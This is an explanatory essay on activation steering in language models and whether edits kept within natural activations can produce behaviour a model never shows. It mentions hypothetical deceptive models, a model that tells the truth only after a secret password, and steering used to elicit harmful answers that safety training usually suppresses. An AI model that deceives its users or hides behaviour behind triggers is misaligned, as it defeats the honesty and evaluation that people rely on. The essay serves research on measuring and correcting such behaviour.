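# Can steering that stays within a model's natural activations produce behavior the model never shows?

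## How steering works, and what "natural" and "never" can mean

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Researchers have used steering to switch a chat model's refusals on and off, to reduce flattery and invented facts, and to give a model a different personality. It needs little data and almost no extra computing. Its best-known fault is that strong steering ruins the text. Researchers usually attribute this to the edit creating internal states that ordinary text never produces, so they usually try to keep edits within the natural range.

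Whether keeping steering within the natural range limits its usefulness depends on the developer's goal. Making a chatbot slightly more cheerful only requires behavior the model already shows, but getting honest answers from a model that nearly always deceives may require behavior that hardly occurs in that range.

### Activations and the basic edit

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the small open model that Braun (2025) steers in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, one for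 each token at each layer.

A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the update in two steps, with h for the vector that enters the layer:

h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(Norm(h_mid))

Attention brings in information from other token positions, the feed-forward part works on each position separately, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. At each position, every step adds to one running vector, called the residual stream, which continues from the first layer to the last. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

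Steering adds one more term to this sum:

h' = h + λv

Here v is the steering vector, a fixed direction, and λ is the coefficient that sets how far to move along it. A negative λ pushes away from the behavior. Such a crude edit can work because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 13 is still present at layer 32, along with whatever the layers in between computed in response to it. The person steering has to choose the layer (usually one near the middle), the coefficient and the token positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues edit every position of the prompt, while others edit only the last.

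### Where the steering vector comes from

The commonest recipe is the difference-in-means vector. Braun's version starts from multiple-choice questions, one of which offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Suppose the aim is to make the model more short-sighted. The researcher makes two copies of the question, appends the letter of the impatient answer to one and the letter of the patient answer to the other, runs both through the model, and records the activation at the position of that letter. After 250 such pairs the arithmetic is simple:

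v = (average activation over the positive copies) − (average activation over the negative copies)

Each question's topic and wording appear on both sides, so they cancel. If the data are good, only the difference between an impatient choice and a patient one remains.

The standard justification for adding an average difference is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in activation space. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) writes an activation as approximately the sum β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, where each d is the direction for one concept, each β is the amount of that concept present, and the directions are nearly perpendicular. Adding more of d₁ then raises β₁ and leaves the other amounts unchanged. The paper derives from this that steering should shift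 the log-odds of the concept (the logarithm of the probability for it over the probability against it) in proportion to the coefficient. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered toward personas such as psychopathy and narcissism, the probability of a persona-matching answer followed the predicted S-shaped curve. The effect was close to linear for coefficients between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that, and the relation failed when the magnitude was too large.

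Braun separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. He judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers. Experiments have found some features arranged in nested shells and others along curves. The weak form is enough to explain why steering often works. Its limits may explain why the same vector can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

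The recipe also requires someone to supply the positive examples, which matters a great deal for rare behavior. Braun writes the behavior into the prompt, so the model is given an impatient answer that it did not produce. Taimeskhanov and colleagues have a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, write 500 responses that display the target concept, then record how the model they want to steer represents them. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, sort prompts by whether the model naturally shows the behavior on them. They prefer this because activations at an appended answer may be distributed differently from activations on the prompt itself.

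If a model never shows the behavior, sorting leaves the positive set empty. Appended answers and borrowed text still yield a vector, but it captures how the model represents the behavior when reading about it, which may differ from the model's state when behaving that way. All of these methods may also fail if the model doesn't represent the concept at all. Bigelow and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for their finding that steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

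### Why strong edits ruin the text

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure two quantities as the steering coefficient varies. Preference is the model's lean toward the target concept, and utility is its ability to produce a coherent answer to the task, regardless of that lean. Asked for a restaurant review, a model with high preference for positive sentiment and high utility praises the food in readable sentences. Their example of low utility, "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", is incoherent but still positive. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose roughly linearly for small coefficients and then leveled off. Utility was highest when the coefficient was near zero and fell in both directions.

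Part of this decline follows from the transformer's arithmetic. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the output scores approach those the model would compute from the normalized steering vector alone. Each layer normalizes its input, so the layers' own contributions stay bounded while λv keeps growing, and the final normalization shrinks everything except the v term toward zero. In the limit, the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. At a coefficient of 200, a vector for "evil" made words such as "horrifying", "destruction" and "terror" the most probable next tokens.

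They also show that, for a simplified model that matches its training data perfectly, any steering raises the average prediction error on that data, because the error is already at its minimum. When the steering coefficient is near zero, the increase grows with the square of the coefficient, so small edits raise the error very little.

Unlike these two results, the other explanation depends on the notion of a natural region. Braun writes that when an edit pushes an activation outside the range that occurs on real text, the later layers have to process representations they were never trained on, which is likely to make the output incoherent. Steering edits are also large. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation it modifies, or longer.

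In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a curved sheet, that may sit inside a space of many more dimensions. If natural activations gather near a manifold within the 4,096 dimensions available, then a long enough push along almost any fixed direction moves an activation away from the natural ones. Xu and colleagues assume that, for inputs the model handles stably, activations lie close to some low-dimensional set with high probability. They also assume that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the farther it is from that set. Curves derived from these assumptions closely fit their measurements of preference and utility.

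The fit supports the idea but does not show where the set lies. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave the set's geometry open, and other accounts in which quality falls smoothly with the size of the edit would probably fit about as well. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) provides more direct support by testing steering with guards that keep the edited activation near its natural range. The behavioral edit was identical with the guards on and off, but the text was more fluent with them on, so some of the damage is separable from the steering itself.

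### Three meanings of "on-manifold"

Researchers who agree that an edit should stay on the manifold can still mean different things by it.

The strictest meaning of "natural" is the prompt-reachable set, which contains only the exact activations that some text prompt produces in the unedited model. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) show in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this set is sparse. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Activation space is continuous, so the reachable activations are isolated points within it. They call everything between these points a hole, and prove that a steered activation almost surely lands in one, whether the steering coefficient is 0.001 or 100. Membership in the prompt-reachable set therefore cannot explain why some steering gives fluent text and some gives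 broken text, because even small edits that keep the text fluent produce activations outside the set.

A looser meaning, the one Xu and colleagues have in mind, is the high-density region: the part of activation space where activations from some chosen body of text are common. Vogels and colleagues give it a working definition. They take activations from prompts on which the model shows the target behavior, reduce them to the directions along which the data vary most, and compute for any new activation x its Mahalanobis distance from the average μ:

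d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The matrix Σ holds the spread of the data in each direction, so a step counts as long if natural activations vary little in that direction. An activation is "in distribution" if its distance falls below the 95th percentile, so about one natural activation in twenty counts as unnatural. The percentile and the body of text are both choices, and changing either would move the boundary.

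The remaining meaning of "natural" is being on the fitted concept manifold, a curve or surface drawn through the average activations for the values of a single concept. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They collect the activations at layer 28, compress them to 64 dimensions, average them for each correct answer, and fit a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages. The curve forms a loop with the days of the week in order. Manifold steering moves an activation along this loop, whereas ordinary steering would move it straight across.

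A point on that loop halfway between Wednesday and Thursday lies on the fitted concept manifold by construction, but it need not lie in the prompt-reachable set, since no prompt has to produce that exact vector. Even the Wednesday average blends the activations of several questions and may match none of them. Whether the halfway point lies in a high-density region has to be measured, because no question in the set has an answer between two days. Conversely, a request for a soup recipe produces activations that are prompt-reachable by definition and probably common in ordinary text, but there is no reason for them to fall on the weekday loop.

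So Mishra and colleagues' claim that steering leaves the manifold is compatible with Wurgaft and colleagues' claim that good steering stays on it.

### What it means for a model never to do something

The word "never" also needs a careful definition. Suppose a deceptive model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, even though a simple classifier can read "Canberra" from its activations. On most other factual questions, it also gives a false answer while its activations encode the true one. Honesty here means saying what the model represents as true, whether or not it is correct.

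One possibility is that the model is not honest *by default*, meaning that it gives false answers in ordinary conversation but true ones with some other prompt or context. Such behavior is common. For their steering experiments, Bigelow and colleagues chose personas to which models assign low probability in ordinary use. They expected a capable model to adopt these personas almost completely after at most 128 examples in the prompt. An unprompted model seems never to answer like a psychopath, but it can do so when given a long enough prompt.

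A stronger claim is that the model is not honest *under any prompt tried*. Whether this is true depends on which prompts researchers tried, as well as on the model. They can test thousands of prompts out of a practically unlimited number, and a model that answers truthfully only after a secret password would not do so in any test that lacked the password.

The strongest claim is that the true answer is beyond the model's ability. If the model never learned in training that Canberra is Australia's capital, changing its disposition won't bring that fact out. If it represents Sydney as the capital, "Sydney" is an honest but wrong answer, and a steering experiment that scores honesty by correctness would wrongly count it as dishonest.

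None of these claims can mean that a behavior is literally impossible. The softmax computes the probability of token i from its score zᵢ as exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token has some probability at every step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it is greater than zero too. An unedited deceptive model therefore assigns some probability to "Canberra". Steering may put the model into internal states that no prompt produces, but the original model could have written any text that the steered copy writes, however improbably.

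The rule for picking tokens can turn a small probability into zero. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes two common rules. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token, so a true answer ranked second at every attempt would never appear, even if its probability were 40 percent.

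Testing a model with only one answer per request can make it seem that the model almost never complies with harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

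If a behavior's probability is far below 1/n, n samples from the model will almost always contain no instance of it. Sampling then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes. Angell and colleagues estimate lower probabilities by steering the model toward harmful answers, sampling from the steered model, and weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in ten thousand. The method works only because the steered and unsteered models can produce the same texts.

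*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. Typical test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, so a behavior absent from the test can still appear regularly in use. Saying that a model "never" shows a behavior therefore means that the behavior is too rare to observe, and the claim is informative only when reported with the number of samples and the rule for picking tokens.

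A disposition such as honesty is even rarer than any single honest answer. Suppose the deceptive model answers each question truthfully with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance of twenty true answers in a row is then about 10⁻²⁶. A developer wants steering to produce this kind of consistent honesty.

### The question and the main answers to it

The question is whether an edit can make a model that usually deceives reliably honest while keeping its activations within that model's natural range. If the model deceives by default but is honest under other prompts, those prompts can supply honest examples, and the natural range plausibly includes them. If no prompt tried has produced honesty, nobody knows whether the range includes it, and the answer may depend on which of the three meanings of "natural" the constraint uses.

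One view is that steering works best within the model's natural geometry, so the constraint improves control and sacrifices little. Wurgaft and colleagues call steering along such manifolds the principled form of intervention. A rival view is that steering can do more than prompting because it uses internal states that no prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues describe it as a stronger channel of control for this reason, and a strict constraint would remove that advantage. Others think the limit comes from the data used to fit the manifold. A manifold fitted to a deceptive model's ordinary conversations will tend to leave out honesty, but one fitted to a wider set of examples may include it.

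## The case for staying on the manifold

Suppose that the natural activations for some concept lie on a circle of radius 1, and that steering moves an activation from one point on the circle to another 120 degrees away. The straight line between the two points passes inside the circle, where there are no natural activations, and its midpoint is 0.5 from the center. A path around the circle reaches the same endpoint through natural activations and is only about a fifth longer (2.09 against 1.73).

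If the seven weekdays sat evenly on such a circle, a straight path from Monday to Tuesday would stay at least 0.90 of the radius from the center and would probably do little harm. A straight path from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the radius from the center. An activation there is almost as close to one day as to any other, so the later layers could hardly recover a particular day from it.

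Wurgaft and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, argue that the usual faults of steering, brittleness and incoherence, arise because it assumes a flat space when the model's representations are curved. In their view, the problem is to find the right geometry rather than the right direction.

In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, Goodfire accepts that adding a steering vector works for concepts that lie on a straight line. It is an open question how many of the concepts that matter for safety do.

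### One curve for activations, another for outputs

The main experiments use simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each kind of question, the team fits a spline through the concept centroids, which are the average activations for each answer. The curve lies in 64 dimensions chosen by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Weekdays and months give closed loops, while letters and ages give open curves. The ages curve has 91 centroids, one for each age from 10 to 100.

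The team also fits a second curve, the behavior manifold, to the model's outputs. For a weekday question, they add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each day and put all remaining probability in a bin called "other", which leaves eight numbers that sum to 1. They average these outputs over questions with the same answer, take the square root of each number, and fit a spline through the results. The square roots put every output on a sphere of radius 1, where straight-line distance is proportional to a standard distance between probability distributions, the Hellinger distance:

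d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The outputs form a ring because when Llama 3.1 8B answers "Friday", it also gives a little probability to Thursday and Saturday. If the model were always certain of its answer, any two weekdays would be at distance 1 and there would be no ring.

Linear and manifold steering then take different paths from a starting centroid h₀ to a target centroid h₁, as t runs from 0 to 1:

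π_lin(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

π_m(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two centroids along the fitted curve, and s turns a position on the curve back into an activation. If the days are numbered from Monday as 0, a path from Tuesday to Friday runs from 1 to 4. Halfway along, manifold steering is at 2.5, the point on the curve between Wednesday and Thursday, while linear steering is at the average of the Tuesday and Friday vectors. The linear formula equals h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), so linear steering adds a difference-in-means vector with a coefficient that never exceeds 1.

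To compare the two, the team places 50 waypoints along each path. They substitute each waypoint for the activation at the last token of a prompt, let the remaining layers run, and average the outputs over 16 prompts. Their score for a path is its energy, the total distance of these outputs from the behavior manifold. For an output p whose nearest point on the behavior manifold is q, the distance is

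d_BC(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum inside the logarithm measures how much p and q overlap. When they are identical, the sum is 1 and the distance is zero. A path has low energy when the edited model's outputs along it stay similar to the unedited model's.

### Three ways to measure the length of a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe both kinds of steering as shortest paths, under different rules for what a step costs. The rule is a metric G, a matrix at each point of activation space that sets the cost of moving in each direction. The length of a path π is then

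L(π) = ∫ √(π̇ᵀ G(π) π̇) dt

where π̇ is the direction and speed of travel at time t. The path of least length between two points is called a geodesic.

Linear steering corresponds to the flat metric, G = I, under which a given step has the same length everywhere and the geodesic is a straight line.

Manifold steering corresponds to a density metric, which makes steps expensive where natural activations are rare:

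G_E(h) = (α e^(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹ I

The term e^(−E(h)) is large where activations are common, and α and β are constants. On the toy circle, let that term be 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, with α = 0.99 and β = 0.01. A step off the circle then counts as ten times as long as a step of the same size on it. The straight line between points 120 degrees apart now has a length of about 17, while the arc's length is still 2.09.

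The third metric, the pullback metric, measures a step by how much it changes the output:

G_F(h) = J_F(h)ᵀ g_y J_F(h) + εI

The Jacobian J_F gives the rate at which each output probability changes with each number in the activation, and g_y measures distance between outputs. The penalty for moving in a direction that leaves the output unchanged is only the small amount ε.

The density metric comes from activations and the pullback metric from outputs, so the two could lead to quite different paths. The paper's central claim is that they lead to nearly the same one. To test this, the team uses a method they call pullback steering. They take 20 outputs spaced along the behavior manifold, from the starting value to the target, and search for activations that make the model produce those outputs. Then they check whether these activations lie along the activation manifold.

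### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The table gives results for the four kinds of question. The first two rows show how well distances between activations predict distances along the behavior manifold. In the last two rows, an R² of 1 would mean a path coincides with the manifold-steering path.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distance, measured along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
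| Correlation with output distance, measured straight | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Path energy, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Path energy, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R², pullback path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R², straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Manifold steering lowered path energy by a factor of 2.8 on average across the four tasks. It also passed through the values in order, so steering from Monday to Thursday made the most probable answer Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Linear steering made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, which the paper calls teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the most probable token was not a weekday.

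The energies are totals over 50 waypoints, and the size of the harm differs a good deal between tasks. For weekdays, the energies imply a typical overlap with natural outputs of about 98 percent on the straight path and 99 percent on the curved one. Most of the straight path is harmless, and the trouble is concentrated in the middle. For ages, the typical overlap is about 76 percent on the straight path and 90 percent on the curved one, so straight paths go wrong over much more of their length.

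Pullback steering recovered the shape of the activation manifold fairly well on three tasks. The match on ages was only partial, but about twice as good as the straight line's.

### Two coordinates, and a car on a hill

A weekday curve has one coordinate, so the team tested manifolds with two using a task in which the model learns a spatial layout from its prompt. They assigned unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, then made a prompt of 2,048 nouns by moving at random between neighboring squares and listing the noun on each. After enough of this text, Llama 3.1 8B predicts nouns that are next to the current one on the grid, and its activations form a bent sheet with the same layout.

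The team fitted a smooth surface to this sheet and steered along each of its coordinates. Moving along one coordinate changed the model's predicted vertical position on the grid but not its horizontal position, and moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering made the predicted position jump between the endpoints. The two coordinates could also be controlled separately on a 9 × 9 cylinder, where one of them wraps around. This is attractive to developers because a common complaint about steering vectors is that they change more than the intended trait.

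The team also trained a small video model on the mountain-car task, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The model predicts the next frame from the previous one and the driver's action. Steering its activations in a straight line from one car position to another produced blurred frames in which the car had no clear position. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the behavior manifold, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06.

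The pictures are better evidence than the correlation, because some agreement between the two curves is built in. The experiment measures behavior as a set of probabilities over car positions, which the team calculates from how close an activation is to the average activation for each position.

### How much the curve itself contributes

In the language experiments, manifold and linear steering differ in how much of the activation they change, as well as in the shape of the path. Manifold steering changes only the 64 PCA components and leaves the rest of the prompt's activation as it was. Linear steering replaces all 4,096 numbers with a blend of two averages, which erases any other information specific to that prompt. Part of manifold steering's 2.8-fold gain may therefore come from changing less of the activation.

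*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) ran the same four tasks with both paths confined to the 64 components, and the curve's advantage almost vanished. On the paper's scale, the weekday energies were 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the spline. The spline did slightly better than the straight path on letters and slightly worse on months and ages.

This result damages the case less than it seems to, because neither path steered well in Oozeer and colleagues' experiments. Only 4 or 5 percent of the waypoints on weekday paths made a weekday the most probable token, and the target day was the most probable token at the end of just 29 percent of paths. When an edit barely works, the shape of its path can make little difference. Their result also conflicts with the orderly progress from day to day that Wurgaft and colleagues report for the same kind of spline.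 One possible reason is that Oozeer and colleagues used 21 paraphrases of each question, so their 64 components had to capture differences in wording as well as differences between days.

Paths through all 4,096 dimensions, computed with an approximation to the pullback metric, gave much better results. On weekdays, energy fell to 0.0085, every waypoint gave a weekday, and the target was the top answer for 76 percent of paths. This supports the idea that geometry matters, particularly the geometry of outputs. On ages, which have 91 possible answers, the pullback path was the best at reaching the target but was neither the most natural nor the most orderly. It put far more probability on the target than the straight path or the spline did (0.79 against 0.14), but its energy was much higher than the straight path's (0.53 against 0.19). It also passed through only 14 percent of the ages in between,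 compared with 95 percent for the spline.

Oozeer and colleagues warn that their comparison is not like for like either, because their method replaces the whole activation and the other two do not. They suggest running a straight path and a spline through all 4,096 dimensions as a follow-up. The ring does seem to persist in the full space. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) fits the weekday spline without first compressing the activations, and the shortest closed tour of the seven centroids still visits the days in calendar order.

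The pullback evidence has a similar weakness. The search in Wurgaft and colleagues' language experiments could change only the first 32 of the 64 PCA components and held everything else at the prompt's original values. It therefore could not find routes that leave the fitted subspace, and those routes bear directly on whether natural behavior requires natural activations. The R² calculation narrows the test further because it counts only the directions in which the manifold-steering path extends.

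Other routes may exist. On months, letters and ages, the team added a small penalty on activations of unusual length to keep the search from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin", which suggests that some unusually long activations can also produce the desired outputs. The weekday search had no such penalty and still reached an R² of 0.77, so the penalty can't explain the whole match. The result shows that the curved route is the one that produces natural outputs within a small region around the natural activations, but it does not rule out equally good routes elsewhere.

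The mountain-car search did range over all 64 numbers in the video model's encoding. The paths it found lay on average 0.29 from the activation manifold, compared with 2.22 for the straight line. But that experiment used an output formula chosen so that each set of outputs determines the activation, at least locally. With target outputs on the behavior manifold, the search therefore had almost no solutions available away from the activation manifold.

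### Interpolation or new behavior

Every path in these experiments runs between two behaviors the model already shows. For example, Llama outputs "Tuesday" for some questions and "Friday" for others, and steering moves it from one answer to the other. The points in between can be new in a modest sense, but the output there is a mixture of the two familiar answers. The experiments are good evidence that following the curve improves interpolation, but they leave open whether it can produce behavior the model never shows.

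The measure of success, path energy, also favors behavior the model already shows, because it penalizes any departure from the model's usual outputs, whether or not the departure is useful. Suppose an edit made Llama answer a weekday question with Monday and Thursday at equal odds. That answer would be readable and might be what the developer wanted. But the unedited model doesn't answer like that, so this one output would be about 0.35 from the behavior manifold, roughly as much as the curved weekday path accumulates over all 50 waypoints. A method that made a deceptive model honest for the first time could score badly for the same reason.

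In one of the mountain-car tests, Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the pullback search with target outputs that took the shortest route between two distributions and so left the behavior manifold. The activations that produced these outputs also left the activation manifold. This is what we should expect if activations and behavior are as tightly linked as they believe. But the tighter the link, the less an on-manifold edit can move the model beyond its natural behavior, so their evidence that on-manifold steering works well is also evidence that it has limits.

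Manifold steering also needs a target centroid, h₁. If a deceptive model is not honest under any prompt tried, there is no honest centroid to use as h₁, and the target has to come from somewhere else. Extending the curve past its last centroid would not solve this, because the open curves are natural cubic splines, which by convention continue as straight lines beyond their endpoints. Manifold steering would therefore become linear steering past the edge of the data.

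Wurgaft and colleagues can answer the objection that they study only familiar behavior with their grid task, in which nouns acquire neighbors unrelated to their ordinary meaning. No regularity in the training data places "film" next to "rain" on that particular grid, so the model must, in their words, "form novel representations and produce novel behaviors". The link between activations and outputs held there too, with a correlation of 0.99 for both the grid and the cylinder. They infer that activation geometry constrains behavior even when training did not supply the geometry directly.

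This suggests that the manifold contains more than what a model does in everyday use. A long prompt can create structure in activation space that ordinary conversation would never reveal, and researchers can then steer along a curve or surface fitted in that context. But the new behavior came from the prompt. After 2,048 nouns, the unedited model was already predicting positions on the grid, and steering moved it among positions it could already represent. In the terms used earlier, the grid behavior is absent by default and present under a suitable prompt. The experiment doesn't include any behavior that was missing under every prompt tried and then appeared through an on-manifold edit.

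### From weekdays to personality

Weekdays are convenient to study because the answer is a single token and everyone agrees on their order. Honesty is harder because a single answer of "Canberra" does not show whether a model is disposed to tell the truth, and nobody knows what sequence of states lies between deceiving and being honest. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as untested, and they are unsure whether a single manifold is the right way to describe such traits.

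Confidence is the closest they come to an abstract trait. In Llama 3.1 70B, they sorted weekday questions by the number of days to add, up to 20. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the activations formed a stack of rings, one for each range of numbers. Steering around a ring still moved through the days in order, with more uncertainty on the rings for larger numbers. They suggest that moving between rings could adjust the model's confidence.

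In later work, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. For refusals from safety training, one direction was enough, and several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five directions together did not capture the full range of behavior that steering can produce. Ordinary linear steering is therefore adequate for safety refusals, one of the traits developers care about most. Refusal in general contexts needs something richer, though the failure of five directions does not by itself show that a curve would succeed.

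*MetaSteer* (2026) finds similar variation across 70 concepts. A single difference-in-means direction represents broad changes, such as switching the language or output format, fairly accurately. It is less accurate for changes in how an argument is framed or how a discussion develops, where the right change depends on context. Honesty may be closer to the second group, since telling the truth means saying something different for every question.

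In *PersonaManifold*, the most direct extension to abstract traits, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) studied personality. They gave three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about 2,000 character descriptions, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict. They asked each persona 40 questions about everyday situations, averaged the resulting activations, and subtracted the average for the same model with no persona. The personas occupied a space of roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, far more than the five traits in the standard psychological model of personality.

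To steer from one persona to another, the researchers link each persona to its nearest neighbors, find the shortest route along these links, and smooth it into a curve. They compared this curve with a straight line on the 50 pairs of personas for which the two paths differ most. In Llama-3.1-8B, replies at intermediate points scored 0.72 for coherence with the curve and 0.58 with the straight line, on a scale based on how similar the replies were to one another. Personality scores moved steadily toward the target on 69% of steps with the curve and 52% with the straight line. Human raters gave the curve 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight line 3.41. Where the space was nearly flat, the two performed about equally well, as the geometric account predicts.

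These results extend the case for curved paths beyond single-token answers, a real advance on the weekday experiments. They don't extend it to behavior the model never shows, because the model already adopts each endpoint persona when a prompt describes it. The researchers included 500 literary characters to cover rare combinations of traits, but those combinations entered the map only because the model could already play them. Their distance measure also treats steps as longer in directions along which the sampled personas seldom differ. This keeps intermediate personas believable, but it also favors routes through common combinations of traits over rare ones.

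## Methods that pull edits back toward natural activations

Steering along a spline requires a concept whose values have a known order, which honesty lacks, so other researchers keep the ordinary steering vector and change how they apply it. Some correct the activation after steering. Others limit how far they move the activation for each input, move it along a curve, or keep its length fixed.

These methods all try to improve the trade-off between the strength of a behavior and the fluency of the text. The best behavior score at each level of fluency forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A correction reduces control if it weakens the behavior at a given fluency, and increases control if it lets a developer steer harder before the text breaks down. Comparing methods at the same steering coefficient can mislead, because a correction that cancels half the steering will also improve the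 text.

### Learning what natural activations look like

Luo, Feng and colleagues describe a repair method in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a separate network, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on one billion activations that a Llama model produced while reading FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. GLP is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by practicing on real samples with noise mixed in:

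z_t = (1 − t)h + tε

Here h is a natural activation, ε is random noise, and t is the noise level, from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network receives z_t and t, and learns to predict ε − h, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until t reaches 0.

GLP trains on activations from the model's middle layer, at every token position except the special token that opens each document. It processes one token's activation at a time and receives no label or description of the text. Its advantage over PCA is that it assumes no particular shape for the natural region.

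Nobody can tell by eye whether a list of 4,096 numbers is a realistic activation, so Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance. This distance is small when two sets have similar averages and patterns of variation. For Llama 8B it was 5.93, while two samples of real activations were 2.60 apart. For Llama 1B the best corresponding figures were 0.53 and 0.22. The generated activations are therefore close to real ones but still distinguishable from them.

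### Adding, noising and denoising

To steer with GLP, the researcher first adds the steering vector as usual to get an edited activation, h'. The next step rescales each number to the average and spread it has in natural activations, then mixes in noise up to a chosen level, t_start:

z = (1 − t_start)h' + t_start ε

GLP then denoises z from t_start down to 0, undoes the rescaling, and passes the result to the rest of the language model. This follows SDEdit, an image-editing method that turns a crude edit into a realistic picture by partly noising it and using a diffusion model to fill in the detail. The noise blurs the whole activation, including the edit's unnatural details, and GLP replaces what was lost with details typical of natural activations. The large-scale content, which should include the wanted behavior, has to survive the noise.

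The noise level therefore sets how much GLP can change. GLP leaves the edit unchanged at t_start = 0, while at t_start = 1 the noise erases it completely and the output is a random natural activation unrelated to the user's prompt. Luo and colleagues used a t_start of 0.5.

A simplified case puts numbers on this. Suppose that natural activations follow a normal distribution with spread σ along the steering direction, in units where the noise has a spread of 1, and that the denoiser is perfect. The share of the push that survives is then

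(1 − t_start)σ / √((1 − t_start)²σ² + t_start²)

| Natural spread along the steering direction | t_start = 0.1 | t_start = 0.5 | t_start = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (σ = 3) | nearly 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Medium (σ = 1) | 99% | 71% | 11% |
| Narrow (σ = 0.1) | 67% | 10% | 1% |

At 0.5, a push keeps almost all its strength along a direction in which natural activations vary a lot, but loses 90 percent of it along a direction in which they barely vary. In this simplified case, a coefficient ten times larger would restore the lost strength, so GLP weakens unusual edits but doesn't rule them out. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution, and GLP may respond to a larger push in more complicated ways.

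Denoising also alters activations that need no repair. When Luo and colleagues denoised unedited activations at t_start = 0.5, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051. Rebuilding the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, raised the loss by 0.198. GLP thus preserves most, but not all, of the information the later layers use.

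The method also takes more compute than steering alone. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times for each edited token, which takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic as running the language model.

### What the correction gained

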